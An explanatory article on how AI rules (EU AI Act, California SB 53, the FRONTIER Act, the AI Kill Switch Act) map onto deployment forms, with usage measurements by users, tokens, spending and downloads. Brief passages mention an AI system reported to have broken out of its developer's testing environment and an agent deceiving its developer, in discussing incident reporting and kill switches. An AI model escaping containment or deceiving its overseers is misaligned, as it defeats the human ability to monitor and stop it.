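# Do AI governance efforts target outdated ways of deploying AI?

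## Ways of deploying AI and how a rule can miss one

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies and public campaigns that try to limit the harm artificial intelligence does. Much of it concerns AI models. A developer makes a model by running a learning procedure over a very large body of data, which produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, but the file does nothing until someone puts it to use. There are several ways to do this, called deployment forms, and they differ in who can watch the use and who can stop it.

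People who write rules for AI nearly always have a particular way of deploying it in mind, though they seldom name it. Critics argue that many rules, and especially the long debate over whether developers should publish their models' weights, are based on ways of deploying AI that newer ones are overtaking. Whether the critics are right depends on the rule and the kind of deployment.

### One model, five deployment forms

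Take an imaginary model, Heron, which its developer has just finished training.

The developer could release Heron as an open-weight model by posting its weights on a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone may download, run and modify them. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, the developer then cannot monitor use, trace misuse to its source or get the file back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that Hugging Face can take the file down, which deters many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. One competent team can also train the refusals out of Heron and publish the result for people without the skill to do it themselves.

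The developer could instead keep the weights on its own computers and let people use Heron through an app or a programming interface. Heron would then be a hosted model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, lists what a host can do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this for a downloaded copy. Hosting often involves a second company. If customers reach Heron through a cloud provider, the provider's controls apply on top of the developer's. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on running models, gives the example of Google's Vertex AI platform, where Google checks pictures that customers send to Anthropic's models for suspected child abuse imagery, separately from Anthropic's filters. A host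 can see requests and answers, but much less of what customers then do with the answers. Tse and colleagues also point out that if a host lets customers train a model further, the extra training can override the safeguards.

Suppose another company builds an agent on Heron, a system that uses tools to take actions over many steps with limited human supervision. The company writes a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, its memory and a loop of steps, and offers the agent on a platform where business customers give their agents accounts and permissions. At least three parties then share control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all ran on models from the OpenAI GPT, Anthropic Claude or Google Gemini families. For HubSpot's Breeze, for example, OpenAI supplies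 the model, HubSpot the platform and a business customer the settings. HubSpot cannot foresee everything its customers will do with an agent, and the customers cannot inspect the model. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four ran autonomously without one. On some business platforms, the only choice was to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

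Embedded AI is AI built into a product, such as a toy or a car that contains Heron. If the product calls Heron over the internet, the host keeps most of its powers. If a shrunken copy runs on the device, its use may leave no trace outside the room, and it is the manufacturer who can send an update or recall the product. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that once a model controls a robot, its errors can become physical hazards, and that managing these takes several firms along the supply chain. Regulators can at least find the product, since it is on sale.

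Finally, the developer may use Heron internally, either before releasing it or instead of releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal use as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and distinguishes this from development because the system is already doing useful work. Staff may run a version without the refusals that outside users meet, and may let it change the company's code or start training runs. Such a system gets no complaints from customers and no testing by outside researchers or journalists.

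The same weights therefore put quite different people in charge:

| Deployment form | Who can see the use | Who can cut off a user | Who can change the model | How a regulator finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The user, and any company that hosts a copy | Nobody, once the user has a copy | Anyone with the skill and the computers | The release is public; most uses are not |
| Hosted service | The developer, and a cloud provider if there is one | The developer or the cloud provider | The developer | Through the public service |
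| Agent on a platform | Model host, platform and customer, each in part | The platform or the customer; the model host can cut off the whole platform | The host changes the model, the platform changes the scaffold | The platform is visible, single agents much less so |
| Embedded product | The user, and the manufacturer if the device reports back | The manufacturer, if the device connects | The manufacturer, by an update | Through the product on sale |
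| Internal use | The developer | The developer | The developer, at any time | By the developer's disclosure or an insider's |

### The four parts of a rule

Whether a rule covers a way of deploying AI in that table depends on the rule's trigger, duty-holder, control point and timing. The trigger is the fact or event that makes the rule apply. The duty-holder is the person or company that must comply. The control point is the place in the chain from developer to user where someone can observe, restrict or stop use. The timing is when the duty-holder must comply, which may be before release, at release, at fixed intervals or after an accident.

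A rule's trigger is easily confused with its duty-holder. The law professor Cary Coglianese uses smokestacks to distinguish them in *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012). If a rule forbids pollution above some level from any smokestack, the factory has to comply, but the individual smokestack is the trigger. If the whole factory is the trigger instead, the duty-holder is the same, but the owner may let one stack emit more and another less, as long as the average stays within the limit.

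AI rules involve the same choice. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares rules based on a property of the model, on how the model is used, and on the kind of organisation that developed it, such as one that spends more than a certain sum a year on AI research. A model-level rule usually relies on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. An entity-based rule that applies to the same developer also covers that developer's smaller models.

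Suppose a rule requires a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to test it for dangerous abilities before making it available to outsiders, and afterwards to close the accounts of users who abuse it. The trigger is training compute together with an outside release, and the duty-holder is the developer. The rule has two control points, the decision to release and the user's account. The developer must test the model once, but must keep closing abusers' accounts for as long as the service runs. The rule fits Heron reasonably well if Heron is above the threshold and its developer hosts it.

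### Three ways to miss

The rule may not apply. If the developer keeps Heron for its own staff, there is no outside release, so neither duty starts. Kwon and Casper describe how regulators can then get stuck, because they need facts such as training compute and what the system does to establish jurisdiction, but have no power to demand those facts until they have it. A threshold can also leave a model out. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024, which could beat many leading models at mathematics and coding although it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold.

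A deployment that escapes one rule is still subject to other law, however. Bennett Moses observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that all conduct is subject to law, whatever technology assists it, and that most new technology creates no need for legal change. Killing with a novel device is still murder, and by the same reasoning, a toymaker whose Heron-powered doll injures a child is still answerable under ordinary product law, even if no AI rule mentions dolls.

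A rule can also apply but bind someone who cannot carry it out. After publishing Heron's weights, the developer still has a duty to close abusers' accounts, but people who run the weights themselves have no accounts to close. Tse and colleagues examined an earlier risk framework, much of which assumes that the developer keeps control of deployment, and looked for measures that stop working when it does not. For models in the middle band of risk, the framework relied on checking customers' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where it runs. All of these measures need a developer between the user and the model. Agents produce a milder version of the problem. Heron's developer could close the platform's account, but that would stop every harmless agent along with the harmful one. The customer who gave the agent access to a mailbox has no duty under the invented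 rule. Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single party is clearly responsible in arrangements like this.

A rule can also miss a deployment because it requires tests at the wrong time. A test before release can't catch everything that a stranger's scaffold will add later. Goemans and colleagues call such improvements, which don't come from a better base model, non-model gains. For internal use, the same test comes too late, since the company may have been using Heron for months. Periodic checks of internal use can miss gradual changes. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February, with no single change large enough to report. With open weights, the developer can do little about Heron after release, so the pre-release test, which looked weak against agents, becomes the most valuable part of the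 invented rule.

The word "outdated" blurs the difference between an obsolete rule and a gap in the law. *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026) reviews 62 works of legal scholarship and defines a rule as obsolete when changed circumstances have made its assumptions wrong, and it has become less likely to do mostly good as a result. A gap is a matter the law doesn't address. A rule that never covered internal use has a gap, and probably had it when lawmakers passed it. The duty to close accounts would be obsolete under Salvador's definition only if lawmakers had written it when developers hosted every model that mattered, and developers had since started publishing weights. Even then, the duty would have failed only for downloaded copies.

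### Replaced or joined

Whether a rule is outdated depends on whether people still use the form of deployment it covers. If a new form has replaced the old one and hardly anyone uses the old one, the rule is wasted effort. If both forms are in use, the rule is still useful but doesn't cover the new form. The remedy is then to add a rule for the new form and keep the existing one, since repealing it would leave the old form uncovered too.

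Many AI models are deployed in more than one way at once. *Beyond Release* (2025), which compares access to several popular models, records that people could use the open-weight model DeepSeek v3 through interfaces hosted by its developer and by other companies, as well as download it. OpenAI already had a hosted service when it published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, and it kept that service running. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run the downloaded models on computers cut off from any outside network, without negotiating a usage policy with OpenAI. A developer can also deploy a model in different ways in sequence. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then gave a wider group hosted access, and released the weights last, after the safety evaluations.

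An old way of deploying AI may survive with a shrinking share of the use, or of the danger, and still take up most of the time of a regulator with few technical staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly worry that a threshold that covers too many models will draw scarce attention away from the dangerous ones. How serious the problem is depends on the actual shares of use, danger and staff time, which nobody can determine from the text of a rule.

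In its strongest form, the criticism is that lawmakers and campaigners have tied their rules to the release of a model, while the power to do harm comes increasingly from scaffolds, platforms and unreleased systems. Critics expect the mistake to last because companies organise themselves around a statute and inertia then keeps it in place. An essay on the legal site Lawfare calls such laws "sticky statutes". Defenders of these rules reply that all of those systems are still built on a base model, which limits what they can do. Goemans and colleagues accept much of the critics' diagnosis but want model-level governance "complemented rather than replaced".

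Judging whether a particular rule targets an outdated way of deploying AI takes several steps, and their order matters. An assessor first reads the rule to find which form of deployment it assumes, then measures where people now use AI and for what. The next step is to test the rule on each form, looking for a trigger that is never met, a duty-holder who cannot act, or a duty that applies at the wrong time. The assessor then consults precedent, including old rules that outlasted the technology they were written for, and forecasts which form may come next. Redrafting comes last, because anyone who starts with it is likely to replace one unexamined form with another.

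## How to tell which deployment form a rule assumes

A statute's definitions usually show which deployment form it assumes, especially the verb that describes what triggers its duties. "Place on the market" suits a product that leaves a factory. "Make available to a third party" covers both a chatbot and a download, but not use by the developer's own staff. "Use" covers the staff too. Once a reader has found the verb, it also helps to check its exceptions, what restarts the duties after the first release, and who can change the definitions later.

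### A law about purposes

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider stated in its manuals, advertising and technical documents. It banned a few purposes, imposed heavy duties on a list of high-risk ones and left most others unregulated. Much of this is in the current law. The Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit and assisting in robotic surgery.

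This scheme assumes that AI is deployed as a finished product with one purpose. For example, a company writes a program that ranks job applicants and sells it to employers. Because the company chose the purpose, it can test the program for that purpose before the first sale. The draft works well for such products, which made up a good deal of the AI on sale in 2021.

Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, has no purpose in this sense. Its developer could truthfully write in the manual that Heron produces text. Producing text is not on any list, so the developer would have almost no obligations. If a small recruitment firm built a CV-ranking service on Heron, the firm would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to answer for training data it had never seen.

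The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, warned the Commission in August 2021 that general-purpose systems did not fit the draft AI Act. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, proposed a clause under which selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the Act. On 6 December 2022 the member states agreed instead that general-purpose systems should meet some of the duties for high-risk systems, and left the details to a later act.

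OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. Lawmakers already knew of the problem, but ChatGPT changed the kind of solution they were prepared to consider. Until then they had mostly argued over how to fit general-purpose systems into the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 instead put separate duties on whoever develops the underlying model. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct in November 2023, but in December the negotiators settled on a binding chapter for general-purpose models.

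This history counts against the simplest version of the critics' case. People who dislike rules for models often propose rules for uses instead, but the AI Act began as rules for uses. Within two years, a new deployment form made that draft outdated, and lawmakers fixed it by adding rules for models.

### What the general-purpose chapter looks for

The new chapter applies when a developer places a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or free. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, list programming interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies as ways to do this. So the drafters considered deployment forms here and chose a trigger that both hosted and open-weight models meet. A developer that publishes its weights under a free licence has less paperwork, unless the model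 is in the upper tier that the Act calls models with systemic risk.

The law presumes that a model belongs to the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the weights secure. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the upper tier because of its capabilities. That lets the EU cover small but capable models such as o1-mini.

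The chapter is weakest for models that never reach a market. It exempts research, development and prototyping done before a model is marketed, and the recitals extend it to purely internal use only in some cases, for example when the model is essential to a service that outsiders buy. For an agent, the chapter covers the underlying model, and which other rules apply depends mostly on the agent's purpose.

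### Sixty-four months, and then eighty

The time between a draft and its enforcement matters because the deployment form in the drafters' minds is the one they could see when they wrote. Counting by calendar month, the AI Act's record looks like this:

| Date | Event | Months since the draft |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission publishes the draft | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
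| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the text | 32 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 52 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 64 |
| December 2027 | The first high-risk duties begin | 80 |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products begin | 88 |

Counting 64 months from the 2021 draft overstates the delay for general-purpose models, since the draft had no rules for them. Measured from ChatGPT's release, the wait for enforcement was 45 months. For the high-risk rules, which were in the draft from the start, 80 months is a fair measure of the delay. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them by 16 months. As a result, the high-risk rules, which still rest on the 2021 assumption, will be the last part of the Act to take effect.

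The high-risk rules are still relevant because employers still buy software that ranks applicants, and the rules will fit that software about as well in 2027 as they would have in 2021. The delay is a problem where an employer has meanwhile switched to ranking applicants with a general-purpose assistant that wasn't sold for hiring.

California moved faster, taking 23 months to get from a first bill to a law in force, even with a veto. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

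### One definition in three states

Some opponents of SB 1047 complained that a compute threshold nobody could update would become outdated. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, they argued that it would eventually cover routine development while missing smaller models that better training methods had made dangerous. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), nevertheless has a fixed threshold. It applies to "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is in the EU's upper tier but outside the Californian law.

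SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the version that passed its first chamber, contains the same words. In that list, "use" fits a hosted service, "copying" and "modification" fit a download, and "combination with other software" fits an agent or a product. The drafters evidently wanted to cover every way of giving outsiders access to a model, and a developer can't avoid the definition by switching from one to another.

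The duty that this definition triggers is much narrower than the definition. A developer must publish a report at or before the deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must add the results of its risk assessments. If another company builds an agent on Heron six months later, that company doesn't have to publish a report, because it did not train Heron. Heron's developer doesn't have to publish one either, unless it has substantially modified the model.

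The words "third party" exclude the developer's own staff, so the states address internal use separately. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that covers decisions about using a model internally. California also requires such developers to send the state a summary of how they assessed the risks of internal use, normally every three months. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies published frameworks as an area of emerging consensus among state and international rules. Frameworks apply better across deployment forms than release reports do, because they govern what the developer does with each of its frontier models, including those that no outsider has used.

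Incident reporting also depends on how a model is deployed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with an early federal draft, notes that the states generally require actual harm before an event counts as a critical safety incident. In California, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent gets out of a laboratory's test environment and hurts nobody, the developer may have nothing to report, unless the agent also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Requiring injury makes some sense for products in public use, but for internal use it excludes most of the early warnings.

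New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has the same compute threshold and much the same duties. Illinois's SB 315 was signed on 6 July 2026. Both laws start to apply on 1 January 2027, although Illinois's framework and audit provisions apply later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The states differ mostly in their reporting deadlines and audit requirements, and none of the differences changes which deployment forms the laws cover. New York and Illinois give a developer 72 hours to report an incident and California gives 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Only Illinois requires an independent audit.

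### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would turn most of this into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, though the text on Trahan's website prints the number as "10✖26". The count includes later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications by the developer, but not the computing a finished model uses while it works or anything a customer's scaffold adds.

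The bill has three tiers. Any developer of a frontier model must publish reports at release and report critical incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also have a safety framework and a yearly audit. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and adds continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. The tiers make the bill partly entity-based, but it applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model, so a very rich developer that has trained only small, capable models has no obligations under it.

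"Deploy" is defined almost as it is in California. "Substantial modification" is the more interesting term, because it determines when a developer must publish again. It means "a significant change in how such model is deployed", such as a new fine-tuning option, the release of a model weight, or a new feature. If Heron's developer has hosted it for a year and then wants to publish the weights, it must write a new report first. The same could apply if it gives hosted Heron a web browser and a payment card. The drafters treated a change of deployment form as an event with its own risks, which few model-level rules do.

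The definition has two limits. First, a change counts only if it "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk. That is close to circular, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for deciding which changes qualify. Second, the definition covers only what the developer does. If an agent platform supplies the browser and the card, the model's abilities grow just as much, but nobody has to report the change.

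The FRONTIER Act is considerably stronger than the state laws on internal use. A developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, and developers in the upper two tiers must send the government a summary of internal-use risks about every three months. In the top tier, outside assessors must also examine internal use. Loss of control is a reportable incident even if no one is hurt. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's internal use, or even its development, if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

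Such an emergency order can restrict "particular means or channels of access", so the Secretary could, for instance, stop downloads and leave the hosted service running. The order would also cover modified copies and new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It therefore wouldn't bind a stranger who downloaded Heron's published weights last spring and runs the model alone, even though it covers the model.

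The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The department must review the threshold every two years and is supposed to set it to cover the models that pose catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". As hardware gets cheaper, more companies pass 10^26 operations with ordinary models, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But a dangerous model also needs fewer operations as algorithms improve. That is a reason to lower the threshold, which only Congress could do.

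One argument for the one-way power is that it assures small companies that an agency will not gradually extend the law to them. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, praised the bill for sparing them "unnecessary federal red tape". Another is that frontier models have used more and more computing, so a fixed threshold might cover too many models before it covered too few. But the critics of SB 1047 worried about both errors, and this power corrects only a threshold that covers too many.

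The bill would override state requirements on developers for transparency, auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. Its preemption of state law has no end date, whereas the earlier draft limited preemption to three years. The bill forbids states to impose "new" obligations, so whether it covers existing laws is open to dispute. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI systems, so they would keep much of the responsibility for agents and products.

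The bill is H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those eleven had reached the House floor. As of December 2026, the FRONTIER Act is not law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

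### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day. Its wording describes a hosted service more plainly than the other texts do. The bill would apply to a company that operates a covered AI system, makes it available through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users, suspend accounts and shut the system down entirely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to take these steps if an incident occurred.

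Only a host has these powers. A developer that only publishes weights probably isn't covered, and could not comply if it were. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. In remarks carried by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill*, Lieu said that the government does not slow down how companies build models, but that "after you complete your model" someone must be able to switch it off. His explanation also assumes that a company finishes a model before deploying it and still controls it afterwards.

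Other parts of the bill apply more broadly. Its definition of an AI system includes software and hardware that operate autonomously by means of AI, so a large agent platform could be a covered company in its own right and might have to be able to suspend a single account. If a model's host had to shut down, a toy that calls the hosted model would stop working, but a toy with its own copy would still work.

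Whether the bill covers internal use is less clear. It covers a company only if outsiders can access one of its systems, but the duty then applies to any "covered technology of such covered entity". Read broadly, that includes the company's unreleased models. A company that sold nothing and used all its systems internally would be outside the bill on any reading.

Under the cost test, a system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing market price. A model can therefore lose coverage when computing prices fall, even though it is as capable as before. For example, if training a model would cost $150 million today and cloud prices halve, the cost falls to $75 million and the model is no longer covered.

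The bill also excludes incidents that happen in "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. Representative Erin Houchin described a possible example in her statement on the other bill, published in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). She cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. A developer could argue that such an escape happened during structured testing, and the government could reply that the test ended once the system got out. The bill doesn't settle this question, which is unfortunate because the bill is about switching off runaway AI.

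H.R. 9917 would require the Secretary to update its definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that. The Secretary could broaden or narrow them, and would have to consider how developers make model weights available. Of the six laws and bills, this one starts with the narrowest assumption about deployment and gives an agency the most freedom to replace it. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed it as in committee in late August, and it too is still a bill in December 2026, with the same deadline.

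### Coverage by deployment form

None of these texts has a ban or licence requirement specifically for publishing weights. Those that mention it treat it as one of several ways to make a model available. These texts therefore don't support the charge that lawmakers are preoccupied with open weights, though the public debate may. The statutes all assume that a large company trained the model and can still answer for what it does. This is true of a hosted service, but less so as other people copy the model, build on it or install it in products.

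In the table, "reaches" means the rule applies to the deployment form and binds someone able to carry out its main duties. "Partly" means the rule covers only some cases, or only the model and not what others do with it. The AI Act has two rows because its two halves apply under different conditions, and the three state laws share a row because their coverage is similar.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Open weights | Hosted service | Agent on a platform | Embedded product | Internal use |
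|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules on purposes: most bans in force, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Partly: once someone gives the model a listed use | Partly: listed uses | Partly: listed uses | Reaches listed products, mostly from August 2028 | Partly: listed uses, such as the developer's own hiring |
| AI Act, general-purpose chapter: in force and enforceable | Partly: the release, not later copies | Reaches | Partly: the model underneath | Partly: the model inside | Partly: narrow cases |
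| SB 53: in force; RAISE Act and SB 315: from January 2027 | Partly: the release, not later copies | Reaches | Partly: the model underneath | Partly: the model inside | Partly: large developers, mainly through their own assessments |
| FRONTIER Act: bill | Partly: the release, not strangers' copies | Reaches | Partly: the model, and features its developer adds | Partly: the model inside | Reaches large developers |
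| AI Kill Switch Act: bill | Misses | Reaches the largest services | Partly: the largest platforms | Partly: devices that call a covered host | Partly, on a generous reading |

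## How to measure where AI is being used

A rule that misses one deployment form may miss most AI use or hardly any of it. It is hard to tell which, because nobody counts use by deployment form. Companies publish the numbers they already collect for billing, advertising or investors, and each of these numbers overstates some forms and omits others.

### Users and customers

Chatbots have the largest audiences. OpenAI's recap of its September developer conference, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), gives a total of 1.2 billion users. A Chinese news report on the event, 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 to more than a billion a year later. The two companies' figures aren't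 comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but appears in only about one in four weekly counts.

A user count also gives the same weight to someone who asks for one recipe and someone who works with the chatbot all day. Google's parent company, Alphabet, gives no figure for daily use, so outsiders can't correct for this. The count also leaves out people who run a downloaded copy of a model or use one through another company's product, because they don't need an account with the developer.

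User counts for AI agents measure how many people use them, not how many agents are running. According to 三易生活, more than 35 million people a week used ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's agents for office work and programming. Each person counts once, whether they run one agent or fifty.

Business surveys have a similar weakness. Ramp, which handles company cards and expenses, can see which of its American customers pay for AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% did in October 2026. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee that month, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was $10,200. The 56.8% figure counts both kinds of firm equally, and it may leave out firms that download free weights and run them on their own machines.

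Asking developers directly avoids the payment problem. In a survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Some of the 79% are only experimenting. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but it also reported that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

### Tokens

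A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. Most providers bill by the token, so they count tokens carefully. The most detailed public token counts come from OpenRouter and Vercel, whose routing services pass developers' requests to hundreds of models.

Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's service rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports 36% for July, and *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports 56% for August. OpenRouter's figures also rose. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on that service, found that open-weight models had about a third of the tokens by late 2025. By June 2026, the investor Tomasz Tunguz put their share at 69% of the tokens he could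 assign to either open-weight or closed models.

These numbers are evidence against the claim that open weights are obsolete. But "open-weight" describes the model more than how people use it. All of these tokens went through a router to companies that run the models on their own computers. Those companies have the same control over their users as the host of a closed model. The count excludes private copies that people run at home. Much of the measured growth in open-weight models is therefore growth in the use of models hosted by companies that did not train them. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act impose duties on developers, so they don't cover most of these hosts.

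Routers also handle only part of the market's traffic. OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Google's own APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, or about 320 trillion a week. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, told its customers in November that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customised models alone, or more than 280 trillion a week. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, cites that figure and calls all the available measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Lambert hasn't seen Amazon or Microsoft break down their cloud usage by type of model, so outsiders can't work out the open-weight share of all tokens.

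Models' shares of traffic also change quickly. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December show that the Tencent model Hy4 flash had lost 65% of its traffic in a week. Promotions account for some of the swings. The news site Dataconomy describes how giveaways by coding tools inflated the token count of one Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports a half-life of six weeks for models on Vercel's service. A regulator who reviews definitions once a year will be looking at old shares, but the problem is limited because switching from one hosted model to another doesn't change the deployment form.

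Token counts especially exaggerate agents' share of AI use, because an agent usually rereads its instructions and everything it has done so far at each step. If its history grows by 1,000 tokens a step, a ten-step task requires it to read 1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens, while a single question might take 1,000. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that just under a quarter of requests in May ended in a tool call (an instruction to other software), but these requests accounted for well over half of all tokens. Vercel's April report put agents' share of tokens at 59%, twice what it had been six months before.

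Researchers have trouble getting usage data more detailed than totals. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025), a study of agents that reach their tools through a common protocol, uses 90 days of OpenRouter logs. The logs contained daily totals of requests and of tokens read and written for each model. The researchers could calculate the average number of tokens per request from these totals, but they couldn't tell what the requests were for.

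### Spending

Open-weight models' share looks much smaller when measured by spending. In August they accounted for 56% of Vercel's tokens but only 14% of estimated spending, so the average closed-model token cost nearly eight times as much as the average open-weight one. Anthropic, whose models are all closed, accounted for 65% of spending in July and 30% of tokens.

Spending is a good guide to which companies could afford to comply with a rule. It is a worse guide to how much they use AI, because prices keep falling. The average price of a token on Vercel fell by 23.2% in August (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Among Ramp's customers it fell by 21% in a month, while their spending on AI rose by 1.65% in October. Someone looking only at spending would have concluded that use had stalled.

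Spending data also largely reflects a few heavy buyers. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Some published figures are calculated from usage rather than payments. Databricks, a data and AI company, multiplies its customers' tokens by list prices to get what it calls wallet share, and warns that this isn't what it bills. The largest total comes from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual market report that puts business spending on AI deployment at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in reporting a large number.

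### Downloads

Downloads from Hugging Face are the usual measure for open weights, and the only one here that includes copies people run privately. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models in *The ATOM Report*. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025, and led by more than 400 million by March 2026. This matters to a legislature considering a rule on the release of weights, because many of the developers whose models people download are outside American and European jurisdiction.

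Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. An automated test may download the same file every night without putting it to any use, while a hosting company may download it once and serve a million people. The counts also miss copies shared by other routes, and a cumulative total doesn't fall when people stop using a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records back to June 2020, with duplicates removed, because the website's public counters, which regulators may rely on, are less precise.

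### Agents, devices and laboratories

No census of running agents exists. The nearest substitutes are counts of tool calls and of users of particular products, which are available only if platforms choose to publish them. A count of tool connections would also give a connection to a weather service the same weight as one to a company's bank account.

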